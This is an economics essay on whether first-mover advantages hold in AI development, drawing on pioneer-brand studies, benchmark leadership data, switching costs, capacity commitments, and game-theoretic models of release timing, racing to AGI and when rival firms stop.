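An early study, *Market Share Rewards to Pioneering Brands* (Urban et al., 1986), examined 82 brands in 24 categories of consumer products and found that brands that entered earlier tended to have larger market shares. But such research can easily miss pioneers that failed, because the usual databases cover only the brands that survived.

Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, tried to correct this by using accounts written at the time. They drew on 450 articles and 125 books to trace about 500 brands in 50 product categories, from breakfast cereal to personal computers. They could identify the first firm to sell the product in 36 of the categories, and they compared these pioneers with "early leaders", the firms with the largest market share when sales began to grow quickly.

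| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| **Failed** | 47% | 8% |
| **Average market share** | 10% | 28% |
| **Leading the market when the study was done** | 11% | 53% |

Early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, or five years in categories that began after the Second World War. In those postwar categories, the typical pioneer led its market for only five years. Many of the companies famous as pioneers were followers. Chux sold disposable diapers 11 years before Pampers, and MITS sold personal computers before Apple.

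The comparison is somewhat biased toward early leaders, because a firm counts as one only if it has already won a large share of a growing market, whereas a pioneer only has to make the first sale. It is therefore fairer to conclude that being first did not guarantee success than that waiting caused it. Golder and Tellis also measured market share rather than profit, so they would count a pioneer as a failure even if it made good money for five years and then left the market. UCLA Anderson Review cites a 2003 study by William Boulding and Markus Christen, which found that being first reduced long-run profits on average.

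Golder and Tellis's sample, however, favored pioneers, because they deliberately included 12 categories with famously stable leaders and seven with well-known pioneers. Even so, only four of the 36 pioneers still led their markets. The pioneers' average market share was 10%, compared with roughly 30% in earlier research. Including failed pioneers explains about half of that difference, because the survivors alone averaged 19%.

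Pioneers of durable goods failed 67% of the time, compared with 28% for pioneers of goods that people use up. Golder and Tellis attribute the difference to faster technological change in durable goods. A later study of European mobile phone companies found a similar pattern. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the pioneers of second-generation networks had higher market shares and profits than their rivals until the third generation arrived, then lost both advantages. If a new generation of AI models has the same effect, AI developers risk losing their advantage several times a year.

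### Seven weeks at the top

Epoch AI combines scores from many AI tests into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, to compare models released years apart. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model has led for as long since, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that from then until June 2026 the lead changed hands 17 times and the median model led for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led the longest in that period, for just over three months.

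Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models, which their developers give away, trail the best models by only about four months.

These figures make the leading companies look less secure than they are, because a company's newer model can take the top spot from its older one. Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models begins with two from OpenAI, released in September and December 2024. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed them on 31 March 2025. Unless some other kind of model led in between, OpenAI was ahead for more than six months with those two models. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, counts only 12 changes of lead between companies since GPT-4.

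The margins are also small. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 and o1 scored 142.7, but their error ranges overlap, so some changes at the top may be measurement error. Since September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, which makes a two-point lead equal to about seven weeks of progress. OpenAI took the record back after 16 days. Even a real lead of this size may be too small for most customers to notice.

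### Why customers can stay longer than the lead lasts

In Ramp's data, the share of firms paying OpenAI was the same in October 2026 as a year earlier, even though the technical lead had changed hands several times by June. If every customer always bought the best model, market shares would swing as often as the index does.

Rapid technical change may itself discourage customers from switching, because a rival's short lead attracts only those who can switch cheaply. Suppose moving to a rival's model would cost a company $50,000 in staff time, and the model is worth $10,000 a month more to the company than its current one. If the rival will stay ahead for a year, the company would gain $120,000 before switching costs, so it should move. If its current supplier will catch up in seven weeks, it would gain only about $16,000, so it should wait.

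A customer can also use a new model without leaving its old supplier. Since OpenAI's share held steady while Anthropic's grew, Anthropic must have gained mainly from firms that added a supplier or were new to AI, unless OpenAI replaced every customer it lost. But a firm that still pays OpenAI may have moved most of its work elsewhere, because a customer who pays by usage can cut its spending without cancelling.

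Demirer and colleagues found that customers respond only modestly to price when choosing between sellers of the same open-weight model, which suggests that they are slow to switch. If customers cared only about price and could switch freely, a slightly cheaper seller would take nearly the whole market. Habit does not explain all of this, because sellers also differ in reliability and speed, and the study could allow for only some of these differences.

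OpenRouter's study of its July 2026 discount found more mixed results. Most customers did not return in the days after the discount ended, but total usage still rose. A short-lived advantage can apparently win lasting business from a minority of customers who do most of the spending. However, OpenRouter has a commercial interest in showing that discounts bring in lasting customers. Its customers are also unusually free to leave, since they can reach many models through one account.

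Losing the sales lead in older markets has been much harder to reverse than losing the technical lead in AI. ARF, an advertising research organization, summarizes a study by Peter Golder, Julie Irwin and Debanjan Mitra of the best-selling brands in 125 categories between 1921 and 2010. It took 12 to 52 years, depending on the era and the type of product, for half of the leading brands to lose their position. Brands that lost the lead almost never regained it, whereas OpenAI regained the top of Epoch AI's index in 16 days.

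A developer can therefore gain from a brief technical lead if it wins customers who would find it expensive to switch. It can keep them after losing the lead, as long as it stays close to its rivals. If the developer fell two years behind, the company in the example would gain $240,000 by switching, and the $50,000 cost would no longer deter it.

### Computing capacity as a commitment

Data centers are strong commitments partly because they take a long time to build. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organization RAND, cites construction times of 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centers and 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip factories. A rival that starts building only after the leader has finished could be short of capacity for years and, like DeepSeek in August 2026, unable to join a price war.

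Most of the protection comes from the finished building rather than the announcement. A developer can delay or cancel a project it has only announced, and rivals who hear of the plan can start their own at once. If they do, the response lag is the difference between the starting dates, which may be only weeks.

If capacity works like output in Stackelberg's model, rivals will build less when a leader commits to building more. This is hard to see in industry-wide figures, because total output rises in that model even though the follower produces less. Sytsma reports that worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure reached $102.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025, or about $410 billion a year, and cites a forecast that AI investment will approach $1 trillion a year by 2027. Such growth could hide one company's cutback, which may mean only that the company expands more slowly than it had planned.

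Growing demand may lead every developer to build more, so a rival's expansion does not prove that the leader's commitment failed. A better test is to compare the rival's spending plans just before and just after the leader announces a large project, when nothing else has changed the outlook for demand. If the rival keeps raising its plans after such announcements, the leader has spent heavily on capacity without gaining the room in the market that the leader has in Stackelberg's model.

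### When a lead feeds itself

The protections above only slow rivals down. A lead in AI might also grow by itself, if better AI helps its developer make further progress. Sytsma distinguishes a temporary first-mover advantage from a "decisive economic advantage", in which the gap keeps widening until the follower can no longer close it on its own. His model has two economies, and he assumes AI can eventually do all the work people do.

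The model tracks how far the leader is ahead in the quality of its technology, in how widely it uses AI and in hardware. The gaps are in logarithms, so a gap of 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much as the follower. When hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial head start has ended, the gaps change each year as follows:

- Change in the technology gap = λₓ × technology gap + β × usage gap
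- Change in the usage gap = ρ × technology gap + λ_z × usage gap

The number β measures how much developers learn from having their AI used, and ρ measures how much an improvement in the technology increases its use. The two λs are the rates at which each gap would grow or shrink by itself. If λₓ is −0.14, imitation halves a technology gap in about five years. If λₓ is positive, the gap grows, as it would if the leader's AI were speeding up the leader's research.

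A lead can grow even when λₓ and λ_z are both negative, because more use leads to better technology, which leads to more use. Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel. The gaps widen if the loop is stronger than imitation, which happens when β × ρ is greater than λₓ × λ_z.

The threshold is low in Sytsma's model. If a technology gap halves in five years and a usage gap in four, β × ρ must exceed 0.024, so a value of 0.16 for each is enough. Sytsma lets both vary between 0 and 1 because nobody has measured them. The table shows how often two numbers drawn uniformly at random from that range would pass the threshold, and how much the result depends on the speed of imitation.

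| Time for imitation to halve a technology gap | β × ρ must exceed | Share of random draws above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Five years** | 0.024 | 89% |
| **One year** | 0.12 | 63% |
| **Four months** | 0.36 | 27% |

In Sytsma's simulations, imitation takes at least about 2.3 years to halve a technology gap. That may be reasonable for rival economies, but it looks slow for AI developers, who overtake each other every few weeks, so his finding that early leads can plausibly become decisive doesn't apply directly to a race between companies. Even with fast imitation, a lead would become permanent if it reinforced itself strongly enough, and a developer does learn about its customers' needs from usage that its rivals never see.

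Hardware shortages slow the flywheel down, but they can also protect the leader if it spends its extra income on more hardware. For this to work in the model, the extra investment has to reach about 2.5% of an economy's annual output, assuming that imitation halves a technology gap in five years and a hardware gap in three and a half, and that learning from use is as strong as Sytsma allows (β = 1). By comparison, cloud infrastructure spending in late 2025 was about 0.4% of world output. A single AI developer can put a much larger share of its income into hardware than a country can, so this route may be easier for a company, unless investors give its rivals just as much money.

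### Is AI research already feeding itself?

The remaining route to a decisive advantage is a positive λₓ. Any positive value makes the gap grow, even without a flywheel. Sytsma allows values up to 0.5, based on estimates by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025). They estimate that recent progress in AI software has been equivalent to doubling computing power every six months, and suggest that automating AI research could make this progress three to six times faster. Sytsma assumes that the speed-up is fourfold, that half of software progress matters for the quality of the technology, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the gain after rivals have imitated the rest.

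The result depends largely on the last assumption. It also requires that only the leader has automated its research. If the follower had equally good AI researchers, both would speed up and the gap wouldn't grow for this reason. The conversion also seems flawed. The calculation gives a fixed amount by which the leader improves faster each year, but in the model λₓ multiplies the existing gap, so a bigger lead grows faster. The two match only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. For larger leads, the model exaggerates how quickly the gap would widen.

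Some evidence fits the view that AI is starting to speed up its own development. The top score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. AI also now does a large amount of difficult technical work. In June 2026, 21 organizations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find such flaws unaided. Selected partners used Mythos before its public release, and a developer can likewise use an unreleased model in its own research, gaining an advantage that an index of released models would not measure.

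The same index also supports a more skeptical reading. Its top score has risen in a straight line since September 2024. If research kept speeding itself up, we might expect the line to curve upward, though the index's scale is abstract, so a straight line doesn't rule out such a speedup. The faster growth began with a new kind of model, which can explain it without automated research. Finding flaws in software is also a narrower task than deciding which experiments to run.

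How often the lead has changed hands is better evidence about λₓ than the speed of progress, because λₓ concerns the gap between leader and follower. If each leader's models had made its own research much more productive than its rivals', leaders should have become harder to overtake. But GPT-4 stayed at the top for a year, and the median stay since then has been seven weeks. This suggests that up to June 2026, AI either gave research little help or helped several developers at about the same time. A developer that sells access to its best model shares some of this help with rivals, who can use the model in their own research.

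This could change if one developer automated much more of its research than the others and kept its best models to itself. How soon rivals noticed would matter. In Sytsma's simulations, a follower that acts while the gap is small achieves much more than one that waits, and a lead built on faster research is harder to stop than one built on usage or hardware. Public rankings might give little warning, because a developer that had stopped releasing its best models would appear to be falling behind.

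## When to release a model if rivals are watching

A developer with a nearly finished model can release it now or keep improving it. Waiting makes the model better and safer, but a rival may release first. If the developer releases earlier than it would like in order to beat the rival, economists call this *preemption*. In the classic analysis, *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985), Fudenberg and Tirole found that if two firms can see each other's moves and react, the first acts so early that leading is worth no more than following.

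### How a rival brings the date forward

Suppose two developers are working on similar models, and being the first to release is worth 10. The models will not be fully ready until month 10, and a developer that releases in month t loses 20 − 2t to repairs, complaints and lost trust. Whoever goes first in month t therefore gains 10 − (20 − 2t), or 2t − 10. The other waits until month 10 and gains nothing.

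A developer that was sure of being first would wait until month 10 and keep the full prize of 10. But if its rival expects this, the rival can release in month 9 and earn 8 instead of nothing. The first developer would then prefer to release in month 8 and earn 6. The release date keeps moving earlier until month 5, when the loss from releasing a model that isn't ready cancels out the leader's prize. The leader then earns nothing, just like its rival, so neither developer wants to go any earlier.

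The first release comes later if the follower also gains something. If following were worth 4, the first release would come in month 7, when leading is also worth 4. The release comes earlier if other people bear part of the cost. If the developer bore only half the cost of releasing early, and customers or the public bore the rest, leading in month t would be worth t, and the race would push the first release to month 0. A developer without a rival would still wait until month 10.

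The effect is milder when the leader's extra profit builds up gradually and ends when the second firm arrives. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014), in *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*, restate Fudenberg and Tirole's game in this form, with a cost of entry that falls over time. In their numerical illustration, a firm earns 440 per unit of time while it is alone in the market and 300 once both firms are in. Solving their equations gives these results:

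| | First firm enters at | Second firm enters at | First firm's total profit | Second firm's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Firms fix their dates in advance** | 11.4 | 13.0 | 611 | 577 |
| **Firms can see each other and react** | 10.1 | 13.0 | 577 | 577 |

The first row corresponds to an earlier model by the economist Jennifer Reinganum, in which firms cannot react to each other. The first firm keeps an advantage of 34 in that model but loses it when the firms can watch each other. Being seen helps the leader in Stackelberg's model, where the leader already has the first move, but here the firms compete to move first.

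Very fast reactions can also prevent the race. In the ten-month example, suppose that a rival that releases immediately after the leader gets half the prize, so each receives 5. From month 7.5 onwards, the rival would respond at once, because 5 would more than cover its cost of releasing early. A developer that went first in month 9 would therefore earn only 3. One that went before month 7.5 would face no immediate response, but would still earn less than 5. Both therefore do best to wait until month 10 and earn 5 each, provided each expects the other to wait. If they expect each other to rush, the first release still comes in month 5. Fudenberg and Tirole likewise found that both firms may wait until a late date if the gain from preemption is small enough.

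*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, shows that even a tiny head start can end a patent race, depending on whether the firm behind can leapfrog the leader. AI developers have overtaken each other every few weeks, so a small lead is unlikely to make their rivals give up.

### When each waits for the other

A follower may also benefit from the leader's mistakes. If following were worth 12 in the ten-month example, neither developer would want to go first even in month 10, when leading is worth 10. Each would wait for the other, in a war of attrition like the one that follows a price cut in Maskin and Tirole's model.

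*Strategic Real Option Exercising and Second-mover Advantage* (Dai, Jiang and Wang, 2022) models two identical firms that can enter a new market, where the second pays less to enter because it can learn from the first. Both delay even after entry becomes worthwhile. Each firm enters at a rate equal to its net loss from waiting (the profit it forgoes minus interest on the cost of entry) divided by what it would save by going second. If the net loss is 1 a month and going second saves 5, each firm enters at a rate of 0.2 a month, and the first entry takes two and a half months on average. The other firm then follows immediately, so the leader never has the market to itself.

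The ulcer drug Zantac is a well-known example of a product that succeeded by coming second. The most useful thing an AI developer can learn from a rival's release may be whether a similar model is safe.

### How safety risk and similarity affect the timing

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models both the rush to be first and the temptation to wait. Two developers each have a technology that may be unsafe. Each can release it in the first of two periods, or test it privately and decide in the second. The tests never flag a safe technology but may miss an unsafe one. A safe technology earns its developer 1 per period if there is no competitor. An unsafe one causes a disaster in the period of its release. Its developer then pays a liability, which may be less than the harm to society, and can withdraw the product. If both technologies are safe and one developer released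 first, it keeps more than half the market in the second period.

Rivalry distorts release timing only if an early release would lose money, on average, in its first period. Otherwise both developers release early, which also gives them the highest joint profit. If the liability equals one period's profit, an early release loses money when the chance that the technology is unsafe is above 50%. If the liability is ten times as large, the threshold falls to about 9%. The model therefore applies mainly to releases that the developers themselves consider risky, and less to routine updates.

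If the tests are perfect, an early release reveals nothing that testing would not, and the developers earn the most together if both wait. But the developer that releases first gets a larger market share later if both technologies are safe. If the two periods count equally, the expected gain from going first is the probability that both are safe, multiplied by the share the first mover keeps above one half. If this gain is larger than the expected first-period loss, both release early, regardless of what each expects the other to do. If the gain is between half and all of the loss, each releases early only if it expects the other to do so, because two developers that share the market also share the loss. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the "fear of missing out".

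The table applies these rules to a technology with a 55% chance of being unsafe and a liability of 1, so the expected loss is 0.10.

| Share the first mover keeps | Unrelated risks | Partly shared risks (correlation 0.5) | Identical risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **60%** | Both wait | Both wait | Both wait |
| **70%** | Both wait | Depends on expectations | Depends on expectations |
| **90%** | Depends on expectations | Both release early | Both release early |

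Developers are more likely to race when their technologies are similar, because if one is safe, the other tends to be safe too. A head start is worth having only if the rival's product also turns out to be safe, since otherwise there will be no rival to compete with. Two models built with nearly the same methods could therefore produce a more dangerous race than two very different ones.

When tests are unreliable, similarity can have the opposite effect. If both technologies share flaws, a developer can find out whether its own is safe by watching its rival's release. Suppose the risks are identical, the chance that both technologies are unsafe is 59%, tests catch 80% of unsafe technologies, and the first mover keeps 60% of the market. If only one developer releases early, it can expect to earn 0.07 and its rival 0.16. If both wait, each can expect 0.10. Both therefore wait, even though their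 combined profit would be higher if one released early.

Choi and colleagues also consider imperfect tests and partly shared risks. As the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, the danger shifts from developers rushing to developers waiting too long. At very high risk, neither developer would release early even if the two could coordinate. Better tests don't steadily reduce either problem. When a developer learns more from its own tests than it would from its rival's release, it has little reason to wait, so a rival's early release makes it more eager to release early too.

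When developers wait longer than is best for them, the delay may still be good for everyone else. If a disaster would be very harmful and the two periods count about equally, society does best when neither developer releases early. Choi and colleagues show that suitable liability can align the developers' joint interests with society's. They suggest that direct regulation may also be needed, because each developer would still be tempted to go first.

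These results depend on a disaster showing up quickly and ending when the developer withdraws the product. They apply less well to an open-weight model, which the developer cannot recall, than to one that runs on the developer's servers. They also apply less well to harm that takes years to appear than to sudden failures.

### A preprint on AI release dates

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) applies preemption directly to AI models. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and Qi calls it preliminary and incomplete. Qi assumes that two developers improve their models at a predictable rate, with diminishing returns. Each earns more from a better model, from an earlier release and from being first. Qi also assumes that better models do less harm to society. In the main example, the first mover gets 70% of the market. The quality figures below come from Qi's formula.

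| | Release time | Quality, compared with the best achievable |
|---|---|---|
| **Two rivals** | 0.38 | 32% |
| **Two rivals who pay a tax equal to the harm** | 0.78 | 54% |
| **One developer without a rival** | 2.40 | 91% |
| **Best date for society** | 2.64 | 93% |

Most of the damage in this example comes from rivalry, because without a rival, even a developer that ignored the harm to society would wait almost long enough. The damage depends heavily on the first mover's share. If that share is 55% instead of 70%, the same equations give a first release at about 1.05, with quality at 65%. Qi finds that a minimum quality standard would work better than the tax because it directly rules out early release.

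One of Qi's less convincing conclusions is that a compulsory waiting period between announcing a model and releasing it would make models worse, because developers would announce sooner and then have to stop improving them. But in Qi's equations the waiting period delays the leader's and the follower's profits equally, so it doesn't change which is larger at any given date. Developers would announce a model when they would otherwise have released it, and the same model would come out later.

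Qi also predicts that the two developers will release at the same time. But with Qi's own numbers, if one developer releases at time 0.38, the other earns about 0.15 by releasing then too and 0.21 by waiting until time 2.40. The other developer should therefore wait, as the second firm does in Fudenberg and Tirole's game.

Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler show that with three or more firms, it can make sense for some to move together. Suppose a third firm joins their example and each firm earns 150 once all three are in the market. Coming second is now much better than coming third, so firms compete harder to be second. The second entry then happens so early that the first firm would have little time alone, and entering even earlier to get that time isn't worth the cost. In the solution to their equations, the first two firms enter together at about 11.0 and the third at 15.9.

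In this example, the first firm enters at 10.1 when there are two firms and later when there are three. Qi finds instead that more developers always means earlier releases, but assumes that the first mover's share doesn't depend on the number of rivals. Whether another competitor speeds up the first release therefore depends on how much it shortens the time the leader has the market to itself.

### Close releases in 2025 and 2026

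Anthropic and OpenAI repeatedly released models within days of each other in 2026. On 5 February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol both came out on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out eight days apart in November.

A company that responds quickly to a rival's launch has to use a model that is already nearly finished. These pairs of launches could therefore show that a company moved a launch by a few days or weeks, but not that rivalry made it develop the model faster.

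Some of the pairs may be coincidences. Suppose each company launches eight models a year, on random days. In the five days centered on any launch, the rival would make an average of 8 × 5/365, or 0.11, launches, so about one launch in ten would have a rival launch within two days. With 16 launches a year each, the share would be about one in five.

| Launches per company per year | Expected pairs within two days | Chance of three or more such pairs |
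|---|---|---|
| **8, on any day** | 0.9 | 6% |
| **8, only from Tuesday to Thursday** | 1.2 | 13% |
| **16, on any day** | 3.5 | 68% |

The two companies had at least three such pairs in 2026. That would be somewhat surprising if each had made eight launches, but quite ordinary if each had made 16. OpenAI released at least eight models or model families that year, and more counting small models and minor updates. People also tend to notice close pairs and forget launches with no rival nearby, which makes the pattern look stronger than it is.

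Qi says the most striking confirmation of the model came in November 2025, when four developers released leading models within six days. Qi dates xAI's Grok 4.1 to 17 November, Google's Gemini 3 Pro to 18 November, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to 12 to 24 November and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 24 November. Even without GPT-5.1, these releases span seven days. Close launches are also more likely by chance when there are four developers. If each launches eight models a year, 28% of launches will have a rival launch within two days by chance.

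There is little direct evidence that a developer moved a release date because of a rival. Qi writes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "Code Red" in December 2025, after Gemini 3 overtook ChatGPT on major tests, and shifted resources to speed up the next release. Qi adds that companies overruled employees who asked for delays, but cites no source for either claim. Choi and colleagues quote a resignation letter in which Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in February 2026, describes constant pressure to set aside what matters most. The quoted passage doesn't mention a rival or a release date.

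GPT-6 Sol is a more suggestive case. OpenAI released it on 22 September and replaced it a week later with the much better GPT-6.1 Sol. If OpenAI knew at launch that the better model was a week away, it must have thought that being on the market a week earlier was worth releasing a weaker one. But it may have found the improvement only after the launch, or planned two releases from the start.

### Evidence that would show a real response

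The clearest evidence that a developer timed its launch in response to a rival would be a record of the date it had planned before learning of the rival's launch, together with the actual date. The planned date would appear in internal schedules and in messages to cloud companies and outside testers, who often need to know it in advance. A developer that brought its launch forward by two weeks after hearing of a rival's plans would be responding to the rival, even if the two launches ended up a month apart. Two launches on the same day would not be evidence of a response if both companies had scheduled them months before.

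Testing records could show whether a developer gave up testing time to release first. If outside evaluators usually get four weeks with a model but only one when a rival is about to launch, the developer probably did. A short test by itself would be weaker evidence, since the new model may differ little from the last one and need less testing.

A delay that directly affects only one developer would help show how its rival times releases, just as one-sided events would help with capacity and prices. If the rival learns of the delay and then takes longer over its own model, it had probably been hurrying to get ahead. A rival that was waiting to learn from the other's release would also launch later, but soon after that release rather than before it. A rival that keeps to its original date was probably not reacting to the other developer at all.

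## When slowing down first leads a rival to slow down too

A developer can move first by deliberately delaying a release or slowing its research, just as it can by rushing. Its rivals can use the delay to get ahead, or they can slow down too. Their choice depends on what they would prefer to do if they were sure the first developer would stay slow.

### Two games that look alike

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries racing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country either develops AGI at a baseline pace or accelerates by spending less on safety. Exactly one country develops AGI first. If either accelerates, both face greater danger from the technology.

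Suppose being first is worth 10 and being second is worth 2. A country that accelerates alone is first 75% of the time. If both countries accelerate or neither does, each has an even chance of being first. The table shows the expected payoffs for two sizes of the shared cost.

| | Shared cost of 1 | Shared cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Both restrained** | 6 each | 6 each |
| **Only one accelerates** | 7 for it, 3 for the other | 5 for it, 1 for the other |
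| **Both accelerate** | 5 each | 3 each |

If the cost is 1, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both accelerate and end up with 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the two-move pricing game. If the cost is 3, a country prefers restraint when the other is restrained (6 against 5) and acceleration when the other accelerates (3 against 1). This is an *assurance game*, in which each player prefers restraint only when the other is restrained. The dividing line is a cost of 2, which is what a country gains by accelerating alone (25% of 8). Doing so raises its chance of being first by 25 percentage points, and being first is worth 8 more than being second.

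In this model both countries choose at the same time, so they may both accelerate out of fear even when the cost is 3, which makes the game an assurance game. Suppose instead that country A moves first and B can see its choice. If A is restrained, B does best to be restrained too, and both get 6. A can work this out in advance, so it needs no promise from B. If the cost is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and B will answer A's restraint by accelerating, which leaves A with 3.

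Public statements seldom reveal which of the two games AI developers are in, because in both, each side prefers mutual restraint to mutual acceleration. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes two chief executives who spoke at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that outcome. Amodei's answer fits both games. Hassabis's answer is better evidence of an assurance game because it concerns what he would do if others held back, although he spoke only of advocating a pause, which is easier than keeping to one.

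Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Suppose both start restrained, and each will accelerate permanently if the other ever does. If the cost is 1 and neither earns anything before AGI arrives, staying restrained is worth 6. Accelerating is worth 5 plus 2 times the chance that AGI arrives before the rival can respond, so it is the better choice only if that chance is above 50%. Restraint can therefore last even in a prisoner's dilemma if rivals can respond quickly, much as fast replies kept players cooperating in Friedman and Oprea's experiment.

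### How others can undo a cut

In the RAND model, one country accelerating is enough to create the whole danger, whereas in climate change every country's emissions add to the same total. Suppose a country gains e − e²/2 from emitting an amount e, and suffers damage equal to half the square of the two countries' combined emissions. Its best response is to emit (1 − E)/2, where E is the other country's emissions, which is the same rule Firm 2 follows in Stackelberg's model. When one country cuts a ton, the other emits half a ton more, because each extra ton does less damage when the total is lower.

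Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, found that after a unilateral cut of this kind, total emissions fall by less than the cut at best and rise at worst. They cannot rise in the example above, because the other country offsets only half of the cut, but other responses can add to the offset. Copeland and Taylor (2005), in *Free trade and global warming*, divide a country's response to cuts elsewhere into three effects. The country may free ride on the cleaner air. It may take over production that has become more expensive elsewhere (carbon leakage). Its real income may also change, which affects how much it will give up for lower emissions.

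A developer that slows down might face both free riding, where rivals feel safer about speeding up, and leakage, where its customers, staff and chips go to them. How rivals respond depends largely on how the danger builds up. If every developer's work adds to it and the harm grows faster than the total, as in the emissions example, one developer's restraint makes it less dangerous for the others to do more. If the danger depends only on the most advanced developer, rivals that overtake the one that slowed down would bring the danger back and share in any disaster.

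### Where two watchful rivals stop

*Racing to Ruin* assumes this second kind of danger. Two firms improve their technology at the same constant speed, and each chooses when to stop for good. A firm earns more when its own technology is better and less when its rival's is. As long as either firm continues, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. The risk of disaster at any moment depends on the more advanced firm's technology. Once both firms have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning from the technology they have built.

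A firm deciding whether to continue weighs how fast further progress would raise its profits against the hazard. Fudenberg and Koh show that when each firm can immediately see the other stop, the technology always ends up between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the level at which a firm would stop if its rival had never started. The ceiling is the level at which a firm would stop if it wrongly believed, at every moment, that its equally advanced rival was about to stop advancing.

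In one of their examples, the ceiling is (1/k) × log((b + c/2)/h), where log is the natural logarithm. The symbols mean the following:

- b is the direct return to capability, the rate at which a firm's own progress raises the value of its market.
- c is the sensitivity of market share to a technological lead.
- h is the hazard at the start.
- k is the rate at which the hazard grows as the technology advances.

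When the firms are level, a small advance raises a firm's profit at the rate b + c/2. The hazard grows until it reaches that rate, and that point is the ceiling. With b = 0.3, k = 0.4 and h = 0.2, their formulas give these results:

| Sensitivity of market share (c) | Floor | Ceiling | Chance of disaster before the floor | Chance of disaster before the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1.0 | 1.0 | 22% | 22% |
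| **1** | 1.9 | 3.5 | 44% | 78% |
| **2** | 1.6 | 4.7 | 36% | 94% |

The race cannot go past the ceiling because each firm can count on the other to stop if it does. Suppose both have reached the ceiling and one stops. Its rival sees that it now faces a competitor that is standing still. Pulling ahead would still raise the rival's profits, but not by enough to justify the hazard, so it stops too, and the firm that stopped first loses nothing.

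A race that stops at a ceiling is still dangerous. With c = 1, two firms that reach the ceiling have a 78% chance of causing a disaster on the way, and even a firm without a real competitor accepts a 44% chance. These percentages depend on the invented numbers, but they show how much risk a firm may accept if it cares only about expected profit. The overall chance of disaster can be lower with a more dangerous technology, because firms stop sooner. If the starting hazard doubles to 0.4, the ceiling falls from 3.5 to 1.7 and the chance of disaster falls from 78% to 63%.

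Unlike the other country in the emissions example, a rival firm shows some restraint when the first firm stops before the ceiling. If c is 1 and one firm stops at 2.0, the other continues to about 2.8 instead of 3.5, because it has less to gain from pulling further ahead of a rival that is already behind. The chance of disaster falls to 64%. But the firm that stopped early ends up with 31% of the market and, at a discount rate of 0.1, can expect to earn about a third less from then on than if both had continued to the ceiling. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh plot for these values, both firms wait and stop together at the ceiling. One firm stops clearly before the other only when c is above about 1.8.

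### When news of a stop arrives late

A developer that stops work on its next model may look the same from outside for months. Fudenberg and Koh therefore also consider firms that learn only after a random delay that a rival has stopped. In their example, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 0.25, the hazard is always 1 and the discount rate is 0.1. The hazard is so high that both firms would gain by stopping immediately.

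The table shows what each plan is worth to a firm per unit of its current profit. Stopping together at once is worth 10, and racing forever is worth 1.2. A firm that stops first waits for its rival to notice and stop too. A firm that stops second keeps racing until it learns that its rival has stopped.

| Average delay | Stop first | Stop second |
|---|---|---|
| **10** | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| **1** | 4.7 | 6.9 |
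| **0.1** | 8.9 | 9.5 |

Stopping second is better in every row, so each firm wants the other to stop first. This is a war of attrition, as in Maskin and Tirole's pricing model, except that here waiting risks a disaster. When detection is fast, the wait is short, because a firm gains little by stopping second and could lose much by continuing. Fudenberg and Koh show that, under fairly mild conditions and with fast enough detection, the technology overshoots the ceiling on average by at most an amount roughly proportional to the detection delay.

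Racing forever becomes an equilibrium if detection is slow enough. In the example, the average detection delay must exceed 15 units of time, although a disaster would arrive after one unit on average. If the hazard is 0.6 instead of 1, a delay of 7 units is enough, which is about four times the average wait for a disaster. Slow detection alone therefore doesn't convincingly explain why two firms would race forever when both know the race is this dangerous.

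Distrust can keep both firms racing. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be reckless, meaning that it will never stop, whatever it sees. With a hazard of 1 and an average delay of 2, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium if each thinks the chance that its rival is rational is below 9%. Between 9% and 17%, two rational firms may either stop immediately or race forever, depending on what they expect of each other. Above 17%, each would rather stop first than race forever. If each firm thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is rational, the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most 4%.

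These thresholds are low because the danger in the example is extreme. With a hazard of 0.6, both firms race forever unless each believes there is at least a 38% chance that its rival is rational. Firms need more trust in their rivals when the danger is moderate than when it is extreme, because a firm that stops alone gives up more profit relative to the risk it might remove.

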